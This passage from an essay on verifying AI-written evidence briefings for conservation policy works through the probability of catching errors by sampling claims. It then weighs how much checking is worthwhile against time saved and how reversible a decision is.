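Each fraction in this product, such as 50/60, is the chance that the next false claim is among those the reviewer did not check. The reviewer will therefore find no errors 57% of the time, even though one claim in 20 is false. A report that "a random check of ten claims found no errors" is then true but gives little reassurance.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the reviewer must check 38 claims:

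| Claims checked | Chance of finding at least one error | Time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 2.5 hours |
| 20 | 71% | 5 hours |
| 38 | 95% | 9.5 hours |
| 60 | 100% | 15 hours |

Finding one error is much easier than finding them all. With 38 checks, the chance of catching all three errors is about 25%. A sample is therefore better for deciding whether to trust a briefing than for correcting it, and a reviewer who finds one error should check the rest of the briefing.

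The figures in the table also hold only if the reviewer recognises every error they check. A reviewer who recognises only half of them has about a 68% chance of finding at least one error after checking 38 claims, and an 87.5% chance after checking all 60.

Random sampling makes sense for estimating how reliable a whole briefing is, but the claims are rarely equally important. If the decision depends on five of the 60 claims, the reviewer should check those five first and then sample from the rest.

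### Whether checking uses up the time saved

A common objection is that thorough review cancels out the benefit of using AI. The objection has some force, because a full check of 60 claims at 15 minutes each takes 15 hours, or two working days, and a rapid review of the kind Avis and colleagues studied takes six working days. AI would have to save more than two of those six days to leave the team better off, and the trial provides no evidence on whether it does. People who write a review by hand also do much of this checking as they write, because they read the studies themselves.

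An adviser may have to choose between an imperfect summary and none, because a minister who needs an answer within days can't wait months for a systematic review. Without a summary, the minister may rely on memory, a lobbyist's leaflet or the one study a colleague happened to read. A partly checked AI synthesis could easily be better than any of these.

But managers often have other options. A manager with an hour could read several entries on the Conservation Evidence website, phone an ecologist, or use AI only to find studies and then read the best three.

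How much checking is worthwhile depends on how easily the decision can be reversed. A warden who plants scrub around a few ponds can remove it if it fails, so a quick check may be enough, as long as someone counts the newts afterwards. A council that lets a builder drain a breeding pond can't easily reverse the decision. Two days of checking would be worthwhile there, and if nobody has time, the council could delay the approval.

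When a delay would do more harm than a mistake, an adviser can still check the few claims that matter most and mark the rest as unchecked. The minister would then know which parts of the briefing to rely on, even if the AI text states every claim with equal confidence.
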